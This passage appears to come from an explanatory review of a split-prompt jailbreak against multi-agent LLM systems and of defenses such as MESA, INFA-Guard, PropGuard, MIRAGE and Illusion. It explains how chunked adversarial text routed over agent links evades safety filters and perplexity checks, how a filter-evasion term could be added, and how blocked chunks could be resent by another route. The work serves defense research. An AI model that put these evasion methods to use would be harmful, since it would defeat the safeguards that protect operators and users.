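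All five filters did best on plain requests, worse on GCG text and worst on the new attack. Llama-Guard-3-8B performed best overall, but its F1 score was nearly 30% lower on the new attack than on plain requests.

### What the drop in F1 means

The F1 score combines the number of harmful items a filter catches (TP), the number it misses (FN) and the number of harmless items it wrongly flags (FP):

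F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

The paper reports only F1 scores, so the counts in this example are invented. Suppose a filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.92. If its F1 falls by 30%, to 0.65, with the same number of false alarms, it now catches only about 50 harmful prompts. A 30% drop in F1 therefore means about five times as many missed attacks, up from 10 to 50. A filter that flagged all 200 prompts would score 0.67, so even a filter with a middling F1 can be useless.

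The paper also does not specify whether the scores count chunks or whole prompts. This matters because splitting a prompt gives a filter several chances to catch it. If a filter has an independent 20% chance of flagging each of five chunks, it will flag at least one 67% of the time. An operator could reject the whole prompt after one flag, but false alarms would add up in the same way. A 2% false-alarm rate per chunk would become almost 10% for a harmless message in five chunks.

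### Why short pieces escape

In a separate test, Shahroz and colleagues cut GCG prompts into chunks of various lengths and ran Prompt Guard and a compressed version of it on the chunks. The filters often missed short chunks and did better on longer ones. The researchers used this test to estimate the detection risk for their routing calculation, but they do not explain how they converted F1 scores into a risk per token.

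Their explanation is that longer chunks give the filter more context. Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbor's front door without a key while the neighbor is away. One chunk might contain "how to open a front door without a key" and the other "while the neighbor is away". The first could come from someone who is locked out and the second from someone watering the neighbor's plants, so a filter that reads only one chunk can't tell whether the request is harmful. A stricter filter would catch more harmful fragments but also flag the same words in innocent messages. Using a different attack, Arif and colleagues found a similar weakness in filters that check messages separately, which can miss harm that arises only when the messages are combined.

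The new attack's chunks may not contain even this much readable text. In the published algorithm, every chunk starts as random tokens and the harmful request has no separate place in the prompt, whereas GCG text usually keeps the readable request. If the researchers' code follows their algorithm, a filter for harmful topics would have little to detect in the new attack, however long the chunks were. This could explain much of the difference in the filters' results on the two kinds of text.

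Another possible check is perplexity detection, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* lists it among the common defenses against prompt injection. Shahroz and colleagues did not test it, although optimized gibberish is an obvious target. Short chunks would make this check less reliable too, because they give it less text to measure.

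### What the experiment leaves out

Shahroz and colleagues wanted to find out whether their routing helps prompts get past filters, but their experiment cannot show this because they cut all three kinds of prompt to the lengths that the routing produced. The differences in F1 therefore come from the text. To measure the benefit of routing, they would have had to send the same text along the lowest-risk routes and randomly chosen ones, then compare how often the filters caught it.

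The detection scores and the main success rates also come from separate experiments, and the description of the main experiment does not mention filters. Suppose 70 of 100 prompts jailbreak the target when nothing blocks them, and 50 of the 100 get past the filters. The number that do both could be from 20 to 50. The paper does not report this combined figure, which an operator would need.

The topology test comes closest to measuring how well the filters protect the target. Every link had a filter, chosen at random from Prompt Guard and two versions of Llama Guard, so every route to the target crossed at least one. The attack still succeeded more often than not, even in chains. The paper does not state whether the filters blocked the chunks they flagged or only recorded a warning and let them through. If they blocked them, the results are strong evidence that the filters offer little protection.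 If they only recorded a warning, the results don't show how well filters protect the target.

All of these filters were on links. Shahroz and colleagues did not test a filter on the target's joined context, just before it responds, or on the response itself. A filter on the joined context would check all the chunks together, whichever routes they had taken, so this one filter would cover every route, as a complete cut does. The attack's loss has no term for evading filters, so the search does not try to disguise the joined text. An attacker who knew about the filter could add such a term, especially if the filter's weights were public.

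A filter on the target's response would not need to interpret the adversarial text, because this attack succeeds only if the target writes something harmful, usually in ordinary language. Meta designed Llama Guard to check responses as well as prompts. Neither position would protect other agents, so an operator would need a separate check for each agent worth protecting, but that may take fewer filters than covering every link in a dense network.

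The filters date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones, such as Qwen3Guard from 2025. They do not show how well those newer filters handle split prompts.

### Choosing which links to check

Researchers have since proposed MESA, INFA-Guard, PropGuard, MIRAGE and Illusion to defend multi-agent systems. The developers did not test them on the attack in "Agents Under Siege", so any benefit against it has to be inferred from how the defenses work.

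MESA, the link-ranking method of Li and colleagues, scores each link on eight measures. Six describe the link's position in the network: how many of the shortest paths between agents use it, whether it has a short detour, whether it has any detour, and three measures of how well connected the agents at its ends are. The other two, measured in trial runs without an attacker, are how much accuracy drops when the link is removed and when its messages are blanked out.

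MESA converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning greater risk, and takes the average:

score(e) = (1/8) Σ r_f(e)

Here r_f(e) is the value for link e on measure f. The method needs no examples of attacks. Li and colleagues also tried learning the weights from attack data, but this did not improve the ranking on networks outside the training data.

MESA was evaluated mainly on 20 customer-service tasks, with one link corrupted at a time. The most harmful 20% of links accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The top 20% in MESA's ranking accounted for 42.9%, compared with 22.0% for a random selection.

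To turn the ranking into a defense, they added a detector that checks whether the receiving agent's other evidence supports a message's claims. If it doesn't, the detector replaces the message with a neutral placeholder.

| Links monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| Top 20% in MESA's ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

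Monitoring a fifth of the links prevented about 95% as many attacks as monitoring all of them. But full monitoring still missed about two thirds of the attacks, so the detector limited the defense more than the choice of links did. More than half of the successful attacks had entered through links outside MESA's top 20%, but monitoring those links too raised the share of attacks prevented by only 1.8 percentage points.

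MESA's ranking was tested on corrupted information rather than jailbreaks, and it may be poorly suited to a split prompt. Two of its measures favor links that the system needs for its task. The attacker needs links that lead to the target and have enough bandwidth, and these may contribute nothing to the task. The detector may also miss a split prompt, because it checks factual claims and a chunk of gibberish may not contain any.

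### Tracing how an attack spreads

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that an attacker controls and "infected" agents that other agents have misled. A neural network uses the messages from each round to estimate the probability of each condition for every agent. The defense then replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent, and a language model removes malicious content from the infected agents' replies.

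The defense was tested on random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. After three rounds, it had reduced the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers from 59.3% to 23.3% in one prompt-injection test, and from 67.5% to 2.1% under attacks through tools.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to trace an attack back to its source. It records what each agent received, remembered and wrote in every round, and scores the responses for risk. A trained model explores the record from the riskiest points to reconstruct how the attack spread, and another language model checks which steps were harmful. PropGuard then corrects the source and reruns the later steps that depended on it.

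The table shows the share of agents that Yan and colleagues found compromised in random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. CSQA, MMLU and MATH are question sets they used in the prompt-injection tests.

| Attack | No defense | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Prompt injection, MATH | 26.7% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
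| Tool attack | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Memory attack | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard did best in all five tests, but the size of its lead is uncertain. For tool attacks, Yan and colleagues measured a rate of 17.7% with INFA-Guard, while Zhou and colleagues reported 2.1% with the same defense, agent model and collection of attacks. The rates without a defense also differed, so the two test setups were evidently not equivalent.

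When Yan and colleagues removed PropGuard's records of received messages, memory and tool results, leaving only the agents' responses, the share of compromised agents rose from 18.3% to 33.7% under prompt injection and from 7.7% to 25.7% under memory attacks. This result is particularly relevant to split jailbreaks because the target's received messages and memory may be the only place where all the chunks appear together.

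However, PropGuard begins its search from suspicious responses, and agents that only relay chunks may respond normally. The first clear sign of an attack could be the target's harmful response, so PropGuard would have to act before that response left the system.

INFA-Guard might have more difficulty. It relies on the rule that every infected agent has an infected or malicious neighbor. When an agent appears to break this rule, INFA-Guard either reclassifies it as harmless or treats its neighbors as suspects. The neighbors of a jailbroken target may only have passed on chunks, so INFA-Guard could overlook the target or replace innocent agents. It also needs to observe at least one round of messages before it can identify an infected or malicious agent, and the attack may be over by then.

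### Hiding the network

The routing calculation requires some knowledge of the topology, so an operator could also try to hide the topology. MIRAGE, the decoy system in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, keeps the real links for the agents' work but rewrites the text that outsiders see to suggest different ones. Across four collections of tasks, an attacker trying to infer the links achieved F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.52 against MIRAGE and 0.59 to 0.69 against a simpler instruction-based defense.

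Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusion* that this does not work if the attacker obtains the real messages, for example by getting the agents to reveal their memories. Their defense adds fake links that carry actual messages, chosen to have little effect on the receiving agent. It reduced the best inference attack's F1 score from over 0.87 to 0.62.

Neither test measured how much a wrong map would hinder a later jailbreak. The attack of Shahroz and colleagues usually worked even in chains, which offer no choice of route, so hiding the routes might make only a modest difference. But a wrong map could also lead the attacker to use the wrong number of chunks or make a chunk too long for its link. Illusion's fake messages might also land between two chunks in the target's context, which could break a jailbreak that depends on exact tokens even if the messages barely affect normal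 work.

### Closing every path

Yang and colleagues conclude from their review that "local protection does not imply path closure", meaning that blocking one step of an attack does not protect the system if the attacker can reach the same result another way. For example, the attacker may find an unfiltered route. Even a filter on every link may leave a path open if it checks each chunk separately, because the chunks can pass and become harmful only when the target joins them.

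They also distinguish containment from recovery, which researchers have evaluated less directly. Suppose a filter blocks the last of three chunks. The first two remain in the target's memory, and the attacker can try to resend the third over another link. In the threat model of Shahroz and colleagues, an agent discards its oldest messages only when its memory is full, so the earlier chunks could remain there for a long time. To recover, the operator would also have to find and delete them, which requires a record of where each message came from. PropGuard keeps such a record, but a filter that only accepts or rejects individual messages does not.
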